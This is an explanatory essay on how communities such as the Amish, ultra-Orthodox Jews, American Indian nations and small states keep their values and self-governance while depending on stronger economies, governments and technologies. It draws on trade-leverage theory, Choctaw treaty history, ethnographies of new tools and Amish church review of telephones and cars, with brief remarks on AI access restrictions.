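# How communities keep their own values while depending on far more capable outside systems

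## The problem and the communities that have faced it

Some communities make their own rules but depend for their living on economies, states and technologies much stronger than they are. Whoever supplies a community with income, power or protection can end up shaping how its people live. The best-known of these communities are the Amish, a Christian group in North America who drive horse-drawn buggies and refuse many modern conveniences at home. Ultra-Orthodox Jews, American Indian nations, the Māori of New Zealand and small states such as Iceland and Singapore have faced versions of the same difficulty.

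Compass Ironworks, a metal shop in Chester County, Pennsylvania, is a fair example of how a community can keep its values while depending on outside systems. Its owner, Amos Glick, and most of his crew are Amish. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Amish ironworkers in Chester County adapt to modern technology* (2025), they make staircases, estate fences and bulletproof barriers for shore homes, resort hotels, city offices and private schools. They twist wrought iron on a computerised German machine converted to run on a battery and hydraulics. Makita batteries power the lights and cordless tools, bottled propane heats a finishing oven the size of a bus, and loans from a Lancaster bank helped pay for the improvements. But many Plain communities (the Amish and related groups such as the Old Order Mennonites) still object to relying on public utilities, and the shop charges its batteries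 from its own oil-fuelled generator.

Amish church rules are stricter for homes than for businesses. Most Amish won't use electricity in the house, according to JLC's *Tools for Amish Woodworkers*, but many communities allow it in a business that generates it on site. The historian Steven Nolt explains the reasoning in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, a 2015 essay on Amish cell phones. The Amish don't object to electricity itself, but they think an unlimited supply in every room signals that the household is ready to plug in anything. They want to decide whether a device is worth having before they work out how to power it, such as with batteries for clocks or propane for refrigerators.

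Glick's shop still depends on its customers, its fuel deliveries and its bank, and would be in serious trouble if it lost any of them. The rule allows those ties and prohibits one that would make many later decisions about appliances feel already settled.

### Dependence, self-governance and value drift

The bank, the fuel trade and the market for ornamental iron are all *outside systems*, meaning larger economies, states, technologies or providers on which a community depends. *Dependence* is reliance on such a system for something the community could replace only slowly or with great difficulty. How hard the thing is to replace matters most. Glick could probably switch battery brands without much trouble (MillerTech, an Amish-owned firm in Ohio, designs its own lithium systems), so he uses Makita without depending on it very much. He depends more on the people who want eight-foot-wide spiral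 staircases, because he could not easily find other buyers.

A community can also become more dependent on outside systems without changing its own practices. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes Daniel, a furniture maker with no internet or email. His mostly non-Amish business contacts gradually moved all their ordering online, which put his business at risk. He found a service that lets him handle email by fax. More Amish people are now in a position like Daniel's than a generation ago. In *21st-century pressures raise dilemmas, shift boundaries in Amish life*, Tim Stuhldreher (2016) reported that most households had moved in that time from farming to wage work or a small business.

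*Self-governance* is a community's practical ability to make, change and enforce its own rules. Among the Amish, this ability belongs to the church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households. Each district sets its own *Ordnung*, the mostly unwritten rules of conduct.

Observers disagree about how well districts enforce those rules. Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. She takes this as a sign of health, seeing members who fit tools to their work in steady conversation with family and church. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who sells stripped-down computers to Plain businesses, is more concerned. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), that the Amish of Lancaster County had "found loopholes" for smartphones and that he was "pretty sure there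 is going to be a big split". Ems began her fieldwork in 2012, and phones have changed a lot since. If the split happens, her interpretation will look too generous, at least for Lancaster County.

*Value drift* is a gradual change in a community's values that nobody decided on. A district that debates telephones and then allows them in workshops has changed a rule, but may have kept its values. Drift is hard to measure because surveys and visits mostly reveal behaviour, and people can change their work or the devices they carry without changing what they care about.

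### Three outcomes that can come apart

Someone who says the Amish have succeeded could mean that the community still exists, that it still makes its own rules, or that its values have stayed the same. Admiring accounts tend to treat these as the same claim.

A community can exist for generations without governing itself. In *American Indian Self-Determination* (2010), Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt write that the United States once managed Indian tribes as "de facto federal programs". Tribal governments generally worked under boilerplate constitutions that the federal government had produced in the 1930s. Their self-rule mostly consisted of advising the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs and complaining about its decisions. The nations still existed when a 1975 law let them begin taking programs back, and in some places the Native language was still widely spoken. Among the Zuni of New Mexico,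 80% of adults on the reservation spoke a language other than English at home in 2000 (the census measure that Cornell and Kalt use for Native language), compared with 3% for the Osage of Oklahoma. Many of those Zuni adults had grown up under federal management.

Values can also shift while a community keeps full control of its rules. A small example is the computer Hoover has sold since 2004, which has word processing, spreadsheets and accounting but no internet, games or music. Some Plain communities banned it as too close to the computer world. More often, he says, communities adopted it, grew dissatisfied that he wouldn't allow more programs, built their own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". No outside authority made them do it. This is one man's account of people who stopped buying his product, but he has no obvious reason to invent it. It doesn't establish that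 the users came to care about different things, only that they ended up using the internet without having set out to.

The numbers are firmer for ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, in Israel. Lee Cahaner and Gilad Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (2025) puts internet use among Haredi adults at 28% in 2008 and 69% now. Births per woman fell from 7.5 to 6.5 over about two decades. But the number of men in religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, well ahead of population growth. The number entering the army or civilian service was just over 3,000 in both 2015 and 2025, which the report counts as a fall of about a quarter relative to population. Haredim thus became more connected to the outside world, but more separate from it in how the men spend their days. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably drove the rise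 in study, so this apparent firmness may be partly a result of government funding.

Finally, values can outlast the community that held them. In the autumn of 2015, New Order Amish from the American Midwest organised one settlement in Bolivia and another in Argentina. The Argentine community eventually dispersed, and some of its families moved to New Order settlements elsewhere, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Those families presumably went on living much as they had before.

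### The cases

The communities differ greatly in size, and the available counts measure different things. Elizabethtown College counts Amish adults and children in groups that use horse and buggy, but leaves out related groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. Cahaner and Malach cover Haredim in Israel, and Daniel Staetsky's *Haredi Jews around the world* estimates the global total. The official American list, the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Indian Entities Recognized by and Eligible To Receive Services* (2026), counts tribes, not people. The official New Zealand estimate, reported in Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026), covers the Māori ethnic group, including people who take no part in any Māori institution. Statistics Iceland (2026) and the Government of Singapore's *Overall Population* (2026) count residents, many of them foreign citizens.

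| Community | Size | Depends on | Tries to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 421,200 people in 3,285 church districts, June 2026 | Outside customers, machinery, fuel and banks | A separate life in close local congregations |
| Ultra-Orthodox Jews | About 2.1 million worldwide; 1,452,350 of them in Israel, 2025 | In Israel, state money for religious study | Full-time Torah study and separate schools |
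| American Indian nations | 575 recognised tribes, January 2026 | Federal recognition, funding and trust protection of land; outside markets | Land, jurisdiction and languages |
| Māori | 932,300 people, 17.5% of New Zealand, June 2025 | The New Zealand state; domestic and export markets | The Māori language and collectively held assets |
| Iceland | 396,500 people, June 2026 | Foreign trade; allies for its defence | Independence and the Icelandic language |
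| Singapore | 6.21 million people, June 2026 | Foreign trade and foreign workers | Independence and room to set its own policies |

Some of these dependences are easy to measure. Singapore has 1.98 million residents who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. About two thirds of them belong to the foreign workforce, which makes up roughly one in five people on the island. Māori authorities, which manage collectively owned Māori assets, sold goods and services worth NZ$1,077 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Stats NZ's *Tatauranga Umanga Māori*. That was 13% less than a year earlier, and their exports fell by 21%. The Māori language is in a more delicate position than the businesses. In a 2018 survey, more than one in six Māori people spoke it, according to Scoop's *More Than 1 In 6 Māori People Speak Te Reo Māori*.

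The communities' legal status varies just as much. Iceland and Singapore are sovereign states, so no higher government can repeal their laws. American Indian nations have their own constitutions, courts and taxes, but remain subject to federal law. Congress can also attach terms to recognition. When it recognised the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina in December 2025, it delayed federal services until the third fiscal year after the law passed. An Amish district is a congregation and has no legal power to govern.

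### Why survivors mislead

What the surviving communities have in common may not be why they lasted. Suppose that 100 communities banned a technology and 10 of them lasted, while 20 communities allowed it and 2 lasted. Ten of the twelve survivors banned it, so someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that bans help. But one community in ten lasted with or without a ban, so the ban made no difference.

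Records of Amish settlements tend to miss those that have closed. Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) lists Bolivia and Mexico under Latin America but not Argentina. It draws on almanacs, settlement directories, newsletters and correspondents' reports, which come mostly from settlements that still exist. The college's population profile gives a net gain of 197 North American settlements since 2017, but not how many opened and closed.

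Survivors may also share some trait that did the real work. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography at Penn State, found that the typical Amish woman has 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish stay. A group with those numbers would grow fast under a wide range of rules about telephones. Anderson names ultra-Orthodox Jews as another of the few American groups to have kept high birth rates through the past century, so two of the most striking cases of survival have large families in common. (Strict rules may be part of what keeps the families large, but someone would have to show that.)

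Studying failed communities would help correct for looking only at those that survived. The two South American settlements are a good comparison because the same movement founded both in the same season, and only the Bolivian one still exists. A researcher who could find out how their rules, farmland and numbers of families differed would learn more than from another study of Lancaster County.

Comparing communities within one group also helps, because they have much in common. Nolt reports that the Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask neighbours to make calls for them, while around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones had been fairly common among the Amish for at least a decade by 2015. These communities share a faith and a national economy, so if they fare differently, their rules are a plausible reason. Cornell and Kalt cite a similar comparison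 across 75 tribes, in which each skilled forestry job moved from federal to tribal management was associated with an extra 38,000 board feet of timber and a 4.5% higher price. But tribes chose whether to take over their forests, and those that did may already have been better organised. Timber output is also only an indirect measure of whether a tribe has kept its values.

Changes imposed from outside partly avoid the problem of choice, since the community didn't pick the timing. In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court overturned the arrangement that had exempted full-time Torah students from military service, and in July 2025 it was announced that the army would send out 54,000 draft notices (University of Navarra, *The Haredi community and Israel's national project*, 2025). Haredi society's response will provide some evidence of what it can protect after losing a legal privilege. The comparison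 is still imperfect, because the ruling came during a war that was already straining relations between Haredim and other Israelis.

People concerned with AI have turned to these cases for guidance on setting terms for a powerful technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who asks for an "Amish-inspired conversation about what we want these technologies to do for us". *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), an essay in Front Porch Republic, favors the Amish practice of deciding together, arguing that one person cannot wisely judge every new form of AI alone. The cases are also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose control of society step by step as AI replaces their part in it.

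## How dependence turns into outside control

An Amish ironworks would suffer if its customers left, but that alone gives the customers no say over church rules. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained when such dependence becomes power. His main example was Nazi Germany, which used trade to gain influence over its smaller neighbours before the war.

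### Who loses more if trade stops

Suppose a large country and a small one trade, and both gain from it. Either government can stop the trade. If a stoppage would cost the small country a tenth of its income and the large one almost nothing, the large one can ask for things unrelated to trade, such as a friendlier foreign policy, and the small one has good reason to agree. But this works only if the small country can't easily buy and sell elsewhere, because otherwise it would lose little by refusing.

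Bulgaria's trade with Germany left it in a weak position. By 1938 Germany was buying 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplying 52% of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Germany also paid above world prices for some East European goods, which made other buyers less attractive. The economist Albert Hirschman thought overpaying could help build influence but wasn't necessary for it. Exporters who depend on a larger country's market will press their own government to stay on good terms with that country anyway, as Hawaii's sugar planters did in the nineteenth century.

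He called this the influence effect and distinguished it from a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to stock up on what it needs and favour reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in the stockpiling of rare earths. He adds that finance has become a major source of leverage, which it couldn't be in the 1930s because international financial markets had broken down.

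A stoppage also hurts the side that orders it, so a threat is believable only if that side can bear the loss. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) estimated both sides' losses for all 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. Using a table of who buys what from whom in 50 industries, they simulated cutting one pair's trade at a time and let the buyers and sellers turn to their other existing partners. Prices stay fixed in the model and some of the lost trade is not replaced, so the results describe the first shock rather than the situation years later.

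If the median pair of countries stopped trading with each other, one side would lose more than four times as much of its economy as the other. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less. The imbalance depends heavily on the size of each economy, mostly because the same lost dollars are a smaller share of a bigger economy, and hardly at all on who runs a trade surplus. Small communities will therefore be the weaker side in almost any trade with an outside system. They can't do much about their size, but they may be able to make it easier to switch suppliers.

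### Measuring concentration

Hirschman wanted a number for how heavily a country relied on a few partners. The familiar version squares each partner's share of the country's trade and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring and adding shares of 80%, 10% and 10% gives 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Four equal shares give 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Squaring gives larger shares more weight. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal partners that would be just as concentrated, which is about 1.5 in the first example and 4 in the second.

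Orris Herfindahl later used this formula in a study of the steel industry. Hirschman's own version took the square root of the sum (Conversable Economist, 2020). Economists now call the measure the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly apply it to companies in a market.

| Partners' shares | Sum of squares | Hirschman's square root | Equivalent number of equal partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |
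| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 85%, 15% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The biggest gap in the index is that it ignores how hard a good is to replace. A country that divides its imports equally among four suppliers scores 0.25 even if one of them is its only source of insulin. Another country might score 0.66 because it buys timber and grain from a neighbour, when a dozen other countries would gladly sell it both. The index also leaves out how much of the economy depends on trade at all, and whether the partners would act together. (Four suppliers in one military alliance may amount to one supplier on the day it matters.)

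Hirschman knew that substitution mattered most, but as Bhattathiripad and Veetil point out, he and nearly everyone after him measured trade flows instead. Their model does better because it traces which other suppliers a buyer already has. However, it still seems to assume that the same fraction of lost trade is unrecoverable for every kind of good, which can't be right for both insulin and timber.

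Leverage also changes much faster than the index when a supplier is close to total control. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, compare a power that controls 95% of an input with one that controls 85%. The target has almost no alternative in the first case, but in the second it has one good enough to let it refuse many demands, even though the index is less than a fifth lower. They think Russia benefited from this. After seizing Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions hurt less than many people expected.

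The same argument implies that a small community needs a second source that works well enough to get by on, even if it is less capable than the main supplier. That may still be out of reach, since a church district or a tribe of a few thousand people could not build a payment system the way Russia could.

Hirschman, in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), criticised his younger self for treating dependence as if it would last. He argued that the weaker country may try harder to escape than the stronger one tries to stop it, because the weaker one thinks about the relationship constantly while the stronger one has many other concerns. His argument seems right for Russia. But the Choctaw, an American Indian nation whose land lay mostly in what is now Mississippi, also paid close attention to the powers around them and still lost their land.

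### Debt and land: the Choctaw

President Thomas Jefferson described how debt could lead to land sales in a private letter of 27 February 1803, *To Governor William H. Harrison*. Harrison governed the Indiana Territory and negotiated with Indian nations there. In outline, Jefferson's plan was for the government to encourage Indians to take up farming and weaving because game was getting scarce. He expected families living on small farms to come to see their forests as surplus. Government trading houses would sell them goods at cost, which private traders couldn't afford to do, so the private traders would leave.

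The trading houses would also let influential people run up debts. Jefferson had observed that when they owed more than they could pay, they became willing to settle the debts "by a cession of lands". He told Harrison that the Indians must not learn of the letter. He wrote that the United States had "only to shut our hand to crush them", though he seems to have believed that becoming American citizens would be the happiest outcome for them.

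Jefferson was in a hurry because he expected France to occupy New Orleans at any moment. He warned that if the Indians hoped for French protection, they would "immediately stiffen against cessions of lands to us". He understood the importance of an alternative partner more than a century before Hirschman wrote about it.

Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983) describes a "play-off system" in which the Choctaw got gifts and better terms by keeping rival European powers in competition for their friendship. This became harder after France gave up its territory in the region in 1763 and Spain gave up its claim to the Choctaw country in 1798. Meanwhile, Choctaw hunters were selling deerskins to traders for guns, cloth and, above all in White's account, liquor. They killed more deer to pay for the liquor, the herds shrank, and eventually the skins no longer covered their debts to the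 traders.

Most of the money was owed to Panton, Leslie and Company, a British firm that had dominated the Indian trade under Spanish rule. According to American Local History Network's *Treaty of Mount Dexter, 1805*, the firm claimed $46,000 from the Choctaw and asked the United States to let Indian nations pay it in land. The government refused, but it was willing to buy the land for cash that would go to the traders.

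The two sides signed the treaty at Mount Dexter on 16 November 1805. The Choctaw gave up about 4.1 million acres in what is now southern Mississippi and south-western Alabama. The text of the *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805* sets out the payments:

| Payment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $48,000 | Debts to merchants and traders, and compensation for damage to livestock and other property |
| $2,500 | John Pitchlynn, for losses and as a mark of the nation's esteem |
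| $3,000 a year, in goods | The Choctaw nation |
| $500 each, plus $150 a year in office | Three leading chiefs |

The first two payments total $50,500, or about 1.2 cents an acre. Almost all of that money went to settle claims, so the nation's lasting gain was the $3,000 a year in goods. Pitchlynn also signed the treaty as a witness, as United States interpreter. The separate payments gave the chiefs who negotiated the sale a personal reason to complete it, though the treaty describes the $500 as a reward for past services to their nation.

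In his *Special Message* presenting the Choctaw treaty to the Senate in January 1808, Jefferson said he had wanted to leave Indians to offer land only under "the pressure of their own convenience". He explained that the Choctaw owed more than their hunting could repay and that their creditors were pressing them. This was accurate, but it left out that he had recommended such debts to Harrison as a way to get land.

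Mount Dexter only loosely matched the 1803 plan. The plan relied on debts at the government's own trading houses, whereas the big creditor here was a private foreign firm. Jefferson had expanded the trading houses to cut that firm out, according to Access Genealogy's *Jefferson, Mixed Bloods and Frontier Defense*. The government's power came mainly from being the only permitted buyer of Choctaw land, which was all the Choctaw had left that could cover the debt, so it didn't need to have lent them any money itself.

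The neighbouring Chickasaw had been through much the same thing a few months earlier. Their leaders George Colbert and Chinnubbee told the United States they had no land to sell. The American agent then found, or revealed, that members of the tribe owed trading companies more than $20,000, according to Chickasaw TV's *A deal struck with the federal government*. In July 1805 the Chickasaw gave up 2.25 million acres for $20,000, less than a cent an acre. The *Treaty with the Chickasaws* also provided a payment to Colbert.

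Some historians think White made the Choctaw look too helpless. Van Hoak, in *Untangling the Roots of Dependency*, argues that they were less poor than White believed and kept some economic independence before and after the United States removed most of them to the west in the 1830s. He also thinks White took Choctaw speakers too literally when they described themselves as poor and needy, which was their custom in negotiations. He says White exaggerated the harm from liquor and overlooked Choctaw efforts to stop the liquor trade.

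The point about diplomatic speech is strong, because a historian who relies on treaty council records will read a lot of it. It weakens the claim that the whole Choctaw economy had collapsed. It weakens the narrower claim about debt much less, because that claim rests on the sums in the treaty and Jefferson's private writing. Even if the Choctaw were coping fairly well, they could still lose four million acres because they owed $46,000 to a creditor who wanted immediate payment.

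### Steel axes and snowmobiles

The missionaries who gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York in northern Australia, thought a better axe would make life easier. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who did fieldwork there in the 1930s, described what followed in *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952).

Only men made and owned the old stone axes, though women used them constantly to cut firewood. A woman or child who needed an axe had to borrow one, usually from a husband, father or older brother, and every loan was a small reminder of who had authority over whom. The stone came from quarries hundreds of miles to the south through a chain of trading partners, whom men met at the big dry-season ceremonies. In myth, the axe was also an emblem of one clan.

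The mission gave steel axes to women and young men as well as to older men. Many older men distrusted the mission and kept away from it, so some borrowed axes from women and much younger men. Men needed their trading partners less, and the ceremonies lost some of their appeal. No myth accounted for the steel axe, and Sharp thought this made people doubt the myths that accounted for everything else.

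Sharp probably blamed the steel axe too much. Settlers had killed Yir Yoront people in the 1860s, cattle stations had taken over land nearby, and the mission was competing directly with the old beliefs. He had no similar group without steel axes to compare them with. *Goods and Gods* (1988), a follow-up study by the anthropologist John Taylor, found more continuity in Yir Yoront life than Sharp's gloomy account suggests. Sharp's point about borrowing holds up best, because it describes a specific change in who had to ask whom. Whether that change was a loss depends on the person, and a young woman may have been delighted to have her own axe.

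The Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in north-eastern Finland, bought their own snowmobiles. Pertti Pelto's *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973) follows them from the first machines in the early 1960s to the early 1970s, when nearly every household had one. Before that, reindeer pulled their sledges, and any family with a herd could train its own draught animals, which found their own food. A snowmobile was much faster, but it required cash for the machine, spare parts and petrol brought from far away. Pelto called this "delocalisation", a shift from local energy to energy they had to buy from outside.

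Snowmobiles also made the Skolts less equal. Households with money bought them early and could round up animals faster. Once most herding was done by snowmobile, families with sledges could no longer keep up, so a purchase that had been optional for the first buyers became nearly compulsory for everyone else. Some families couldn't afford one or sold reindeer to pay for it, and many dropped out of herding. This happened without any fuel company planning it or any supplier having to threaten anyone.

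Pelto's critics doubt that the snowmobile caused all of this. The Skolts had lost their old territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and Finland had resettled them around Sevettijärvi. Tim Ingold's *The Skolt Lapps Today* (1976) gives much more weight to that resettlement and its effects on how people worked together. Sámi herders in Finnmark, over the Norwegian border, also took up snowmobiles, and their herds grew very large in the 1980s, with help from state subsidies. So the snowmobile doesn't ruin small herders everywhere. Pelto's finding that herders came to depend on cash and fuel is better supported, because this happened almost everywhere they adopted the snowmobile.

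The two technologies shifted power in opposite directions. Steel axes spread some of the older men's authority to other people, while snowmobiles gave an advantage to families that already had money. Either effect would have been hard to predict without knowing who had controlled the old tool.

### Switching off digital services

Hirschman thought mostly about pairs of countries. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, internet traffic and cloud computing tend to run through a few hubs, because everyone wants to use the network that everyone else uses. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarizes their argument that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can do this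 without owning the hub, as long as the hub's operators must obey its laws.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague experienced some of this outside control in 2025. In February the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in the sanctioned official's "disconnection".

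Those statements are compatible because the court kept its service while Khan lost his. But they don't establish whether Microsoft cut Khan off or the court did so to protect everyone else's access. If the court did it, the sanctions worked through fear of a wider stoppage, much as Hirschman would have expected. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

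A much larger interruption came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all its customers. It called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

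Users abroad lost the models for nearly three weeks, until the US government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Americans lost the models too, but they could lobby their own government. A hospital in Spain or a software firm in Kenya had no vote and no contract with the Commerce Department, and it lost access even if it had paid Anthropic on time.

The harm to customers would have depended on how easily they could replace the models. The order named only two, so most customers could presumably switch to an older Claude model or a competitor. Someone who used Fable 5 to draft letters could switch in an afternoon. A firm that had built and tested a product around it had more trouble during the three weeks, while an organisation running a model on its own computers would not have been affected. Still, the obvious replacements included models from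 other American companies, which the same government could restrict in the same way, so counting those companies as separate suppliers would make the concentration index understate the risk.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and the US government did not ask foreign users for anything. The ban therefore isn't evidence that the United States has used AI to make another country change its policies. But it did show that the government could stop access quickly and with little regard for existing customers, which will make any later demand more believable.

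### Leverage and value drift

*Leverage* is the power someone has over a community because they can withdraw what it depends on or change the terms. It requires someone willing to use it, though the community's belief that they are willing can be enough. Clayton and colleagues note that the most powerful threats are never carried out if the targets comply, so a record of actual cut-offs will understate leverage.

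Leverage depends on someone's choices, so it can be limited. The weaker side can find a second supplier, as Singapore has tried to do with its trade. The stronger side can also accept rules on its own behaviour. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant power often gains by doing this, since other countries will then stay in its network instead of paying to build alternatives.

Neither remedy does much about value drift, which can happen without a threat or anyone directing it. A rival snowmobile dealer would have made the Skolts less dependent on any single supplier, but would probably have sped up the changes that Pelto described. A treaty in which the missionaries promised never to take back the steel axes would not have changed the position of the older men of the Yir Yoront. It might have helped if each community had decided who could have the new tool, and on what terms, before most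 people came to rely on it.

The Choctaw faced both problems, one after the other. If White is right, their reliance on traders' goods grew through many separate purchases over decades, and no one had to plan it. The American government then used the resulting debts to obtain land in a single treaty. A rule against buying on credit could have helped in the 1770s, but by 1805 it was too late, and the Choctaw needed a more patient creditor or a second buyer for the land.

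## Deciding as a group before adopting a technology

Skolt households bought snowmobiles individually, and by the time the effect on herding was clear, most herders needed one. Amish church districts try to judge a new tool while only a few members have it. Often one member gets the tool, and the others wait to see what happens before deciding whether to forbid it.

### How a district reviews a tool

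Suppose a builder starts carrying a cell phone to work. His neighbours and ministers notice whether he takes it home in the evening and whether other builders begin to want one. People talk about it when they visit each other. According to Nolt, decisions mostly grow out of this informal talk, together with tradition and the opinions of nearby districts. The builder may push the limits for months or years before the church either gets used to his phone or asks him to pull back. Leaders can also allow something temporarily before they put it to the members, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*

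The formal review happens twice a year, at a council meeting two weeks before the spring and autumn communion services. Unbaptised young people and other non-members wait outside during the part about rules, as Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church* explains. The bishop goes over the Ordnung aloud. He then tells the members that the ministers agree on it and would like to hold communion, according to a churchgoer's account in Amish America's *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?*

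The meeting mostly reaffirms old rules, which leaves more freedom to use tools too new to have rules. In Nolt's example, a district renews its ban on telephones in the house without specifying how far away a shared phone must be, so it could be at the end of the lane or in a workshop beside the house.

Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The average district has about 128 people, many of them children, so the voters all know one another. The leaders are normally a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men. Districts choose ministers partly by lot. Members nominate married men from their own congregation, and each man with enough nominations picks a hymnbook. One of the books contains a slip of paper with a Bible verse, and whoever picks that book serves for life without pay. Districts choose bishops from among the ministers in the same way. A businessman who wants looser rules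 would find it hard to campaign for such a job.

An Amish church district needs more than a bare majority to settle a dispute. It holds communion only when it is "at peace", according to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*, and an unresolved quarrel can stop the service from taking place. A determined minority can therefore delay a change. But the district also needs wide agreement to keep enforcing an old rule that many members no longer believe in.

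Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung. If a member uses a forbidden device, a leader usually speaks to him privately first. If he keeps using it, the members may take up his case at the council meeting, where he can confess and give the device up. If he refuses, he risks excommunication and shunning.

### What members look for

In *Amish Technology*, the technology scholar Jameson Wetmore (2007) describes two kinds of reason the Amish have for accepting or refusing a tool. They want their tools to support values such as humility, equality and simplicity, and they want to stay visibly different from their neighbours. Horse-drawn buggies serve both aims. According to a summary of his article by Peaceful Societies, an academic website, buggies all travel at 10 or 12 miles per hour and look much alike, so it is difficult to show off in one. They also make their drivers recognizable as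 Amish. Because the Amish want to remain different, they can reject a harmless device on the grounds that everyone else has it.

The sociologist Donald Kraybill gives a religious reason for this separation. He told Michigan Public (2013) that the Amish see life on earth as part of a journey to heaven, and that a pilgrim shouldn't become "too engaged and too embedded in this world".

Ems heard more about families and daily life. The leaders she interviewed worried that new tools would weaken people's sense of purpose, and some ministers feared that private text messages would make affairs easier. She concluded that the Amish care little about how a device works and a great deal about what it would do to the people around it. For Nolt, the main worry is that technology makes people self-reliant. Someone who has to hire a driver or share a telephone stays indebted to others, a little like the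 Yir Yoront women who had to ask for an axe. (That comparison is also a reminder to ask who gains from the borrowing.)

These criteria often conflict. A telephone helps a family reach a doctor, but it also lets them skip a visit to a lonely aunt. The members still have to decide which matters more.

### The telephone and the car

Bell opened a telephone service in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1879, but rural lines spread only after its main patents expired in 1893. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) reports that a competing company had reached the Amish settlement in the south of the county by 1900. Advertisers told farmers they could use the telephone to check market prices, get help quickly in emergencies and visit with people. An anti-telephone tract called the lines "a sinful network".

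Some Amish families installed telephones, then quarreled over gossip that had spread along the lines. The dispute peaked in 1909 and 1910, and in 1910 the Amish households disconnected as a group. The church had decided that a telephone removes too much of a conversation, including dress, body language and silence. But telephones were useful, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Over the following decades, business owners moved their booths closer to their shops.

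The Lancaster Amish thus had about ten years to observe the telephone in use, and they were able to give it up after some of them had adopted it. But Umble writes that disputes over the telephone among the Amish and the Old Order Mennonites cut some members off from their churches.

Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and over roughly the next two decades most Amish churches settled on refusing to own cars but accepting rides in them. One Amish man told Wetmore that with a car, young people can "go to town and have a good time", which he thought destroys family life. The writer Kevin Kelly explains on his blog, The Technium, that Old Order Amish avoid owning a vehicle so that they don't come to depend on it and the industry behind it. They will still call a taxi or share a hired van to a factory job.

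In 1927 an Amish congregation in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, separated from neighbouring ones, mainly over how strictly to shun people who had left. Under its bishop, Moses Beachy, it soon allowed cars, and the Beachy Amish still drive them.

Since then, the ban on owning cars has changed much less than the rules on telephones. One likely reason is that people can move a telephone closer to the house a few yards at a time, but they can't adopt a car gradually. Cell phones made the problem worse. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s because new housing developments had no landlines yet, and one man told Nolt that they became "okay 2.0". The phones later gained cameras, texting and, especially after 2007, fast internet access, so the builders now had a different device from the one their churches had been getting used to.

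Some districts still managed to give up technology their members had already adopted. In Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, Nolt found churches whose members had replaced their cell phones with cordless phones that carry calls over a wireless network but can't send texts or go online.

### Thousands of separate trials

The Amish have no central authority, so at any given time some districts allow technologies that others forbid. A cautious district can wait and see how a tool affects neighbouring districts and the non-Amish, who usually have it first.

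Waiting is more useful when there are many districts to watch. Suppose a device would do obvious damage in one district out of ten. A church that watched ten districts would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one bad case (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that watched thirty would have a 96% chance. These figures hold only if the districts are independent, which they aren't. Nolt writes that churches want to stay "in fellowship" with their neighbours, which keeps their rules similar. The damage must also show quickly. If a device takes fifteen years to weaken family ties, a church can't learn much from watching thirty districts that adopted it last year.

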